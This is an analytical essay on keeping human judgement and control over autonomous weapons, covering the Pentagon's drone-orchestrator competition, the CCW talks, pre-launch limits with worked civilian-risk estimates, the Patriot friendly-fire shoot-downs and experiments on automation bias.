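The Pentagon is trying to raise fan-out with software that turns ordinary language into orders for machines. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), together with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy, opened a competition for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", with up to $100 million in awards. DIU (2026) asked for software that can turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of many makes.

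Breaking Defense describes the aim as enabling one service member without special training to direct a whole group of air, ground and sea vehicles. The sample orders include placing vehicles one to five in a formation and holding position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The first order is a simple play. The second also requires the software to determine what counts as a threat, and the operator may assume it uses the same criteria she does.

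Companies had until 25 January to enter, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days. The competition has increasingly difficult rounds, which DIU calls sprints, and a company that fails one is eliminated. It was planned to run for six months in five phases, from software development to live tests. The later phases were to include finding targets and eventually engaging them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

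The entrants reportedly include Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI, which work together on the whole project. OpenAI takes part through a partner, Applied Intuition, but contributes only functions such as voice control, not target selection. Several defence officials worried about generative AI in weapons and wanted it to translate commands but not control the drones' behaviour. That boundary may be hard to keep, because translating "hold position unless a threat crosses the line" into precise instructions partly determines what the drones will do.

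The guidance for companies addresses one of OFFSET's worst problems. It requires the orchestrator to keep working when connections fail and to show operators realistically which vehicles they can reach and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Commanders would then at least know when their display was half a minute out of date.

On 19 November, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation focused on whether operators could task, manage and understand different vehicles through software that works with many makes and can handle larger fleets. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload.

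Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, who helps run the Navy's work on unmanned systems, said the programme was building capabilities that "cut operator workload". The announcement gave no figures to support this claim by the sponsor. The department says it will publish the results when the competition ends. The original six-month schedule would have ended in the summer, but the results were still not public by 19 November.

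Plain language could shorten some interventions. If the operator in the worked example can speak an order in four seconds instead of spending ten on menus, her fan-out rises from ten unarmed robots to 23. But if she also has to check each target for 30 seconds, the interaction takes 34 seconds instead of 40, and she can still direct only three. Speaking may also interfere with the rest of her job. The OFFSET commanders already found it tiring to talk to teammates while they worked, and controlling a swarm by voice would add to the talking. But an infantryman who needs his hands for his rifle and his eyes for the woods ahead may have no better way to give an order.

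To judge the orchestrator, outsiders would need to know how many vehicles each operator directed, how much training the operators had and how often the software misinterpreted their commands. They would also need to compare the same operators' performance on the same mission with the orchestrator and with ordinary controls, including the time spent checking targets.

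## What must a commander decide before release?

Once jamming cuts an operator's link to an autonomous weapon, the only control left is the instructions the weapon carried at launch. A commander who releases loitering munitions therefore has to decide beforehand where they may search, for how long, what they may hit and how often. Governments agree that this takes human judgement but disagree on how much.

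### The wording of the standard

Under the Pentagon's directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British policy is that weapons that identify, select and attack targets should have "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO members adopted "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as a principle in their 2021 strategy on AI. Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control".

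Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) think that people who use such phrases all want to keep humans involved in the use of force but disagree about how and when a person should exercise control. Their report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is a joint study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

States have sought common wording in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Experts first met informally in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on a draft, which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records the experts' provisional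 agreement that lawful use requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate "on the basis of the rolling text", which was then in an earlier version. They were backing the draft's formula, which is less demanding than some campaigners wanted. Varella (2025) names Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland as the statement's drafters in *Make It or Break It*. The 42 included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members but not the UK, according to the campaign group Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts more than 70 states that had taken the same position by August 2026.

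The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's delegate complaining afterwards that a few delegations had pushed through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. One deleted paragraph dealt with making and acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

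Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended applying the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the automatic transcripts, the chair and the Turkish delegate both speak of control and human judgement, with "human" applied only to the second, which suggests that the recommendation failed. If so, a government could argue that software which keeps a munition inside its area provides the control, and that a person need only supply the judgement.

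Turkey said for the record that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the result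 and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations at the United Nations in October. For now, a captain who sets limits for his munitions must follow the existing law of war, his country's policy and his orders.

### Can anyone test whether judgement was appropriate?

Suppose two captains launch the same munition over the same valley. One has spent 20 minutes comparing recent drone pictures with the map, while the other has copied the search area from last night's order. Both can claim to have exercised context-appropriate judgement, and an inspector has no agreed minimum standard for disputing either claim.

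Boulanin and colleagues recall that the experts knew about this weakness in 2019, when they concluded that the type and degree of human involvement needed clarification. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported in 2026 that the experts were still struggling over the wording, although they had long agreed that human judgement and control were important.

A late change weakened one requirement. The December 2025 draft required states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair later decided that understanding is hard to ensure, and changed the text so that states need only ensure the weapon can be understood. A state might meet this version by providing a clear manual, even if the captain never reads it.

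A good argument for open wording is that a Phalanx gun on an empty sea and a munition near a village need very different amounts of human attention. A fixed minimum of five minutes' thought per attack would make the Phalanx useless against missiles and would still permit a careless launch near the village. Words like "reasonable" work in civil law because courts give them meaning case by case. But few targeting decisions reach a court, and secrecy hides much of the evidence, so military judgement may stay undefined for much longer.

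The experts' partial solution was to keep the open phrase and add measures that an inspector could check. For example, an inspector can check whether a captain's order had an end time, even though she can't measure whether his judgement was appropriate. The measures in the December draft include a responsible chain of command, a timely way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on what it may do on its own. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep this level of detail.

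### Human control or human command?

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They base part of their case on Australian doctrine, which defines control narrowly as authority over part of what other units do in carrying out orders. Command is broader and includes accountability and leadership.

Hepworth and colleagues add that war disrupts the arrangements that control relies on, for example when a team leader dies or a subordinate loses contact. A robot that needs approval for every step then stops working, but a robot can carry on if the leader has already stated the intent and set a risk threshold.

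This is a problem for any government that takes "control" to mean a permanent radio link, but few seem to. Turkey expressly rejected that meaning. Boulanin and colleagues count limits set before launch as a form of control, and these limits closely resemble the rules and constraints that Hepworth and colleagues want a commander to set. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "control" means.

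The proposal also does little to make the standard testable, because "meaningful" is as vague before "command" as it is before "control". A captain who orders his munitions to stop the tanks at low risk to civilians has given a command, but the munitions can't use "low risk" until somebody turns it into an area, a time and a classifier setting.

A more serious objection is that command may exist only on paper. A battalion commander may command 200 munitions without having looked at the limits of any of them. If one hits a bus, the commander is clearly responsible, but that responsibility did not make the passengers any safer. Naming a commander also doesn't meet the ICRC's demand that humans keep control over the use of force itself, so that machines never make life-and-death decisions. Human command is a good way to assign responsibility, but a state that adopts it still needs specific controls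 on what the weapon can do.

### Four limits

Boulanin and colleagues say the difficulty arises because something in the surroundings triggers the attack, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. The law still requires the user to be reasonably certain of the effects and able to limit them.

One recommendation is to combine controls on the weapon's settings, controls on its environment, and human supervision with the ability to intervene. Supervision needs a working communications link, so control of a weapon that is out of contact depends on its settings and environment. The December draft lists four things a commander can limit before release: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

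A limit on area keeps the munition away from people and objects outside that area, provided that its navigation is accurate. Jamming often disrupts satellite navigation along with the radio link. Suppose the captain wants every strike to fall inside a square with sides of 2 kilometres, but the munition's position may be wrong by 200 metres. He has to move each boundary inwards by 200 metres, leaving sides of 1.6 kilometres. The area shrinks from 4 to 2.56 square kilometres, so he loses more than a third of the ground he wanted to search.

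A limit on duration keeps the munition from acting on old information. The captain may know from a drone that no friendly troops are across the river at two o'clock and that none will cross before three. If the munition can search until six, he is relying on a plan that may change while he can't reach the munition. But an early end time gives him fewer chances to attack, since the munition will miss tanks that arrive ten minutes later.

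The ICRC cares most about limits on target type. It wants states to allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it was gone by July 2026. A tank keeps its status, but a civilian bus that became a lawful target by carrying soldiers may be carrying passengers again by the time the munition finds it. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it doubts that they can reliably spare the wounded or those who surrender.

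Even when a commander permits only a narrow type of target, the weapon chooses which targets of that type to attack. Just before the experts adopted their report, the chair classed such a weapon as autonomous, as the Pentagon's directive does. A captain who permits "tanks" therefore can't be sure which tanks he has attacked, or whether their crews were trying to surrender.

The number of engagements limits the possible damage. A munition that destroys itself in its attack can attack only one wrong target, so releasing 30 risks up to 30 such attacks. A commander can release fewer munitions or, if they can communicate, set a shared limit on their total number of attacks.

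All these limits fail if the weapon can change them. Under the December draft, states should therefore ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time. A munition that widened its search after finding nothing would in a sense still be serving its purpose, but it would be searching an area the captain had not set.

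### Estimating wrong attacks before launch

A commander can roughly estimate what the limits allow. Suppose the captain at the river chooses an area of four square kilometres with an average of five civilian vehicles per square kilometre. He sends enough munitions to attack everything they identify as a tank, and their classifier mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks.

expected wrong engagements = density × area × error rate = 5 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.4

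There are 20 civilian vehicles in the area. If the weapon's error rate is 2 per cent per vehicle, the captain should expect an average of about four wrong attacks in ten similar missions. If the rate is 5 per cent, he should expect an average of one per mission. Assuming errors are independent between vehicles, the chance of at least one wrong attack in a single mission is about 33 per cent at the lower rate and 64 per cent at the higher one.

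The search area is the factor the captain knows best, because he sets it himself. But he can't assume that risk falls in proportion to area, because tanks and civilian vehicles use the same roads. If he restricts the search to one square kilometre around a junction, he may find 12 civilian vehicles there, where an even spread would give five. The expected number of wrong attacks would then fall from 0.4 to 0.24, not to 0.1.

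The captain has to estimate the density of civilian vehicles. A drone can count vehicles in the open, but it will miss those under trees or in barns, and its count is valid only for the time of its flight. Steps taken in the area can change the density more than any other number in the estimate. Boulanin and colleagues suggest using such weapons only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out for the duration of the operation. If roadblocks reduced the density to one vehicle per square kilometre, the captain could expect 0.08 wrong attacks, a greater improvement than he would get by cutting the error rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. He can't set up roadblocks on a bank that the enemy holds, but he could release the weapon during the hours when farmers are asleep.

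The captain knows least about the error rate. He gets it from testers, who may have worked in quite different landscape and weather, and with different vehicles. As Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned, a classifier's performance can fall quickly when conditions change. An average error rate can also hide the fact that the classifier nearly always mistakes one local type of tractor for a tank. Proving that the rate is as low as 2 per cent takes a great many trials.

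The error rate is also partly a choice, because somebody decides how high a classifier's score for an object must be before the munition attacks. Suppose there are three tanks and 20 civilian vehicles in the area. At a strict setting, the classifier recognises 70 per cent of tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. At a looser setting, the figures are 90 and 5 per cent. The looser setting raises the expected number of tanks found from 2.1 to 2.7 and the expected number of wrong attacks from 0.4 to 1, an increase of 0.6 in each. Hepworth and colleagues assign this kind of risk threshold to the commander, but an engineer may have fixed it in the software months earlier.

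A limit on the number of engagements prevents more wrong attacks when the classifier's errors occur together than when they are independent. If the errors are independent, a limit of two attacks lowers the expected number of wrong attacks per mission only from 0.4 to about 0.39, because three or more errors in one mission are rare. But if the classifier makes no errors in 49 missions out of 50, and in the fiftieth fog makes it mistake all 20 vehicles for tanks, the average is still 0.4 and the same limit cuts it to 0.04. Munitions with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a limit probably prevents more wrong attacks than a calculation with independent errors would indicate.

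The calculation does not settle whether the captain may attack. By law, he must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and a wrong attack on a bus with 40 passengers is much worse than one on an empty van. But the calculation does give him an estimate to use in that judgment, and he can compare it with the same estimate for artillery or for a munition under a pilot's control.

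### How the numbers age

The estimate is most accurate when the munitions take off. Suppose ten more civilian vehicles enter the area every hour, and fresh munitions continue the search until the captain's end time. The table assumes that the munitions detect every vehicle and classify it once.

| Length of search | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected wrong attacks at 2% error | At 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
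| At launch | 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 30 minutes | 25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| One hour | 30 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Four hours | 60 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

A four-hour search triples the expected number of wrong attacks, even with the same weapon and area. Traffic is also unlikely to arrive at a steady rate. It may be almost absent at 3:00 a.m. and heavy at 5:30, or the first explosion may send families from the village onto the road.

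The error rate can also become outdated as light, mist and smoke change during the night. Circling munitions may also look at the same vehicle several times. If the 2 per cent applies to each look and the looks are independent, a vehicle seen three times has a 5.9 per cent chance of being mistaken for a tank at least once. For the original 20 vehicles, that would raise the expected number of wrong attacks from 0.4 to 1.2. A captain needs to know whether the testers measured errors per look or per vehicle, and this information may not be in the manual.

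The December draft would prohibit using these weapons if the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. A captain whose estimate is between 0.4 and three wrong attacks can hardly anticipate the effects. He can narrow the range most easily by ending the search sooner. If he still needs to cover the road until six, he can send a munition to search for half an hour, check the road again with a drone and then decide whether to send another. This takes more drones and more of his attention, and it gives up some of the persistence that made the weapon attractive.

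### Orders written for later

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which shares its main title with the paper by Hepworth and colleagues, Kate Devitt proposes making such decisions in advance through a formal "advance control directive". The name comes from the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves. People would deliberate before the operation and authorise later actions, including those too fast for anyone to follow or too slow for anyone to stay attentive.

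A directive for the river might contain the following, to take an invented example:

- the purpose, which is to keep enemy tanks from crossing before six and leave the bridge standing
- the permitted target, the area and the hours
- a ceiling of two attacks, and no strikes within 300 metres of the bridge
- the captain's estimate of civilian traffic, with the time of the drone flight behind it
- the classifier's tested error rate and the conditions of the test
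- the events that cancel the permission, such as loss of position or fog
- the name of the person who approved it

The munition needs only some of these entries, and the rest help people review the captain's decision. A battalion lawyer could see before launch that the traffic count is five hours old, and an investigator could see afterwards what the captain knew. The entries would also give an inspector evidence of whether the captain's judgement was appropriate.

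The medical comparison has limits. Unlike a patient, who decides about his own body, a captain decides about people on the far bank who have not consented. Even patients find it hard to foresee what they will want in circumstances they have never faced. A doctor can also consider whether the patient had this situation in mind, but the munition applies its instructions as they stand. A directive for a weapon therefore has to be more complete than one for a doctor, and it should expire sooner.

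The directive could also become a form that officers copy. If the captain needs 40 minutes to prepare one and the tanks will arrive in ten, he will use last night's. Staff could prepare directives for likely situations in advance and leave only the area, the hours and the traffic count for him to fill in. He would then have to read what they wrote, and he might trust it without checking, much as people with automation bias trust a machine's output.

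### What remains to study

Nobody has shown how well officers can turn intent into limits. The brigade commander at the river wants to delay the enemy until six, so she might set the limits as "tanks, this area, until six". If the enemy gives up at five and turns back, those limits still permit an attack, though she may prefer to save her munitions. Researchers could give the same intent to 20 captains and compare the areas, times and ceilings they choose. If the largest area is five times the smallest, the intent is not determining the limits, and a template or a second reader might help. The researchers would also need to test the limits in cases where the enemy does something unexpected and the plan fails, because limits that fit the plan may then work against the intent.

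It is equally unclear whether commanders can predict what a weapon will do within the limits they have set. The December draft required those responsible to be able to anticipate the effects adequately, which researchers can test. Before each simulated mission, a captain could estimate how many attacks the weapon will make, where they will fall and how likely a wrong one is. If his estimates are sound, a wrong attack should occur in about one in ten of the missions where he put the chance at 10 per cent. If trained captains predict no better than colleagues who know only the size of the area and the length of the search, their training has not taught them to foresee what the weapon will do.

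## Can people steer or stop a system once it is operating?

Even limits that a captain sets carefully can become unsuitable if the situation changes after launch. For example, two munitions may be circling over the road to the river when a drone shows a column of refugees turning onto the road. If the radio link still works, the captain's operator can order the munitions to break off. The operator can also steer them by changing their tasks, limits or priorities in flight, but either order has to arrive in time.

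### Five steps against the clock

An operator who wants to stop an attack has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and transmit an order. The weapon then has to respond. The steps follow one another, so their times add up:

time to notice + understand + decide + transmit + respond < time until impact

Suppose a munition mistakes a bus for a tank from 1,500 metres away and flies toward it at 50 metres a second. The operator has 30 seconds to stop it. The times in the table are invented.

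| Step | At the river | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees a warning that the munition has chosen a target | 6 |
| Understand | She opens the picture and recognises a bus | 12 |
| Decide | She chooses to stop the attack | 4 |
| Transmit | The order travels through a relay drone | 2 |
| Respond | The munition pulls up and turns away | 3 |

The steps take 27 seconds, so she saves the bus with three seconds to spare. If she spends the first ten seconds after the warning dealing with another munition, she needs 37 seconds and is too late to save the bus. An operator working close to her fan-out is nearly always busy with some machine, so such delays are likely. A faster radio would save her two seconds at most, while a clearer picture might save her five or six.

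Steering a munition usually takes longer than stopping it, because the operator also has to find a better task. Before she sends it to another stretch of road, for example, she has to know who is there. Stopping also needs preparation, because engineers must decide beforehand whether a munition that breaks off an attack will circle, fly home or destroy itself over empty ground.

When one person reviews many attacks, she has less time for each. If weapons propose twelve engagements that all need an answer within two minutes, a single reviewer has ten seconds for each. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, she can complete only two before time runs out, and checking all twelve would take six reviewers. If one of the twelve proposals is wrong and a single reviewer picks two at random to check, she has a one in six chance of finding it.

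What happens to the other ten proposed attacks depends on the default. If the weapons wait for approval, they don't attack, and some tanks may get across the river. If they fire unless someone stops them, the ten attacks go ahead unchecked. The reviewer could also approve the ten at a glance, and the log would then list twelve human approvals even though she had properly checked only two. Setting narrower limits before release would leave her fewer proposals to check.

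### How Patriot crews came to trust the machine

The US Army has decades of experience supervising an automated weapon, the Patriot system, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the system too much. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

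Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and ambiguous. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was therefore not to use automatic mode.

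In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because the missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came out of the war confident in the system. It then shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned without success against relying on automatic mode.

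### Two shoot-downs in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar.

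The battery's crew had little information that could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a friendly radar with a code, was not working. The aviation news service FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure, although the equipment had seemed normal to the Tornado's crew. Vital parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so it was operating in what FlightGlobal calls "autonomous mode". The phrase here means that the battery was working alone, not that software decided to fire.

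The newly trained operators saw a track that the system had classified as a missile. They had received no reply identifying it as friendly and had little help from other units. They believed they were defending themselves and fired when the aircraft was 25 kilometres away. A real missile flying at 800 metres a second would have covered that distance in about half a minute.

After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby to get a second look before the system could fire. In April, Patriot tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor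 searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley gives a slightly different account and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. In both accounts, agreement between several posts did not prevent the error. Crews who use the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

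An operator has to know what state a machine is in to steer it. The second look failed between the decision and the response because the tactical director's order, which was sensible for a battery in semi-automatic mode, had a different effect in automatic mode.

### What investigators concluded

The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the RAF's board of inquiry found the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. The board found no single cause but several contributory factors, including the failed IFF. According to FlightGlobal, the British report also listed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its firing doctrine and the crew's training as key factors.

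The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three shortfalls in the Patriot system's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. The system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries received too little information from other air defence systems. Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved only nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new displays, software and training.

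Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in about 20,000, so a crew could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing a serious error. But Patriot faced so few real missiles that those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. An operator could therefore learn from experience that the system was nearly always right and still be badly wrong to trust it at the moment of firing, which helps to explain both the trust and the deaths.

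An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Their training was mostly rote drills, which prepared them badly for an ambiguous track.

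Hawley concludes that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly, and that a poorly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice. US rules had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years, but he found that having a person at the console was often enough to satisfy them, even if no one had tested whether that person could exercise control. The Army has since taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they had not practised.

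Hawley is an insider whose earlier advice the Army ignored, so he has some reason to stress its mistakes. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the reliance on automation, even though it called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and one probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage.

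After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request approval, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, in which people who intervene too much could be overwhelmed.

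Militaries still mistake aircraft for missiles. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both people on board ejected safely.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Army had told Patriot crews to trust the system, so the shoot-downs can't show how readily people defer to software without being told to. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft.

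In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. It was randomly right or wrong.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. These figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them, because switching is an error only when the advice is wrong.

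In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring the errors. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer and civilians an 18.2 per cent chance. In the raw counts, which use a larger base, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent.

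The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the civilians. Paying attention to testing would help an officer whose software came with accurate test results, but in this experiment the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions.

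A second finding is less certain. Kahn and colleagues classify about 45 per cent of trials in both groups as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received AI advice about 524 times, and random advice would contradict them only about half the time. The analysis counts 516 trials, nearly all 524. Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

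The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it. The cadets knew more about AI and did better during practice, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for the first two differences but may not account for every other difference between the groups. The cadets were also students identifying aircraft in a survey of about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake.

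The order of events probably matters even more. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who receives twelve proposed targets sees the software's answer first. An army could make reviewers judge each picture before they see the label, but this would use more of their ten seconds. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gives no alert. An operator who expects a warning about every bus may not check for a bus that the munition has labelled a tank.

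Better software won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits what happened with Patriot, where a long run of correct classifications gave crews little practice at catching a wrong one.

### What an interface can add, and what it costs

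Operators can only correct mistakes that they can see. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, examines the displays and controls that operators use to monitor a weapon, change its settings, override it or switch it off. Remote operators depend on this interface for nearly everything they know about the weapon.

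Puscas sets two conditions for an interface to work as a means of control. Engineers must make it usable, so that operators can achieve their goals with it, and operators must have adequate training. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons gain autonomy, because their interfaces tend to become more complex. If a weapon continues to learn in service, operators also need further training to keep their understanding of it up to date. Puscas interviewed eight experts and drew partly on lessons from the vehicle industry, so her findings are more useful for identifying problems than for measuring them in combat.

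One remedy is to have the AI explain its conclusions, for instance with a dashboard that shows part of how it reached them. Puscas considers such efforts important but warns that they make the interaction more complex and can compromise human control.

An explanation of the AI's decision could take up time a reviewer needs to check the target. A reviewer who has ten seconds and spends six reading confidence scores and a coloured map of the features behind the decision has four left to look at the vehicle. The explanation may also repeat the AI's error. If the software has mistaken a pole on a tractor for a gun barrel, a bright outline around the pole could make the mistake more convincing.

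An explanation is worth displaying if it makes a sound check faster. If a display directs the reviewer to the right part of the picture and cuts a proper check from 45 seconds to 20, she can properly check six of the twelve proposals instead of two. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that designs work best against automation bias when they encourage people to verify the output independently. Showing the original video beside the label would be one way to do this. The same research suggests that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or demand too much thought.

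Some of the most valuable information is very short. In April 2003, a one-line message that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode and would fire when ready might have helped the tactical director more than any explanation of how the system classifies missiles.

An operator can do little about a bad display in the middle of an attack. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It calls for certification before the military awards a contract, to show where a system can be trusted and when it is likely to fail. Hawley's experience supports the concern about timing. He says most substantial evaluation takes place when development is nearly complete, and there is rarely time or money to redesign the system. Training and staffing can still change after delivery, though he considers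 the human side harder to fix than the technology.

### The September 2026 hearing in Washington

Members of Congress heard similar concerns at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said AI can influence the decisions leading to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final decision. Their concern therefore covered decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons.

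Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. She gave Ukraine as an example of AI cutting the time for decisions from hours to minutes, and said that the person who decides often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the software.

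The Pentagon wants this speed. Its 2023 AI strategy aimed for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, helped a team of 20 in a US Army corps perform about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each member of the smaller team was responsible for about a hundred times as many. The software does work that staff once did by hand, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice an error.

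Armed forces could find out whether reviewers really check targets before approving them. Their systems can record how long each reviewer looks at a proposal, which evidence she opens and how often she rejects one. A headquarters that approved 500 targets in a row, spending four seconds on each, would struggle to show that anyone had checked them. But a few rejections would not prove that the checks were good, since the reviewer might have rejected the wrong targets.

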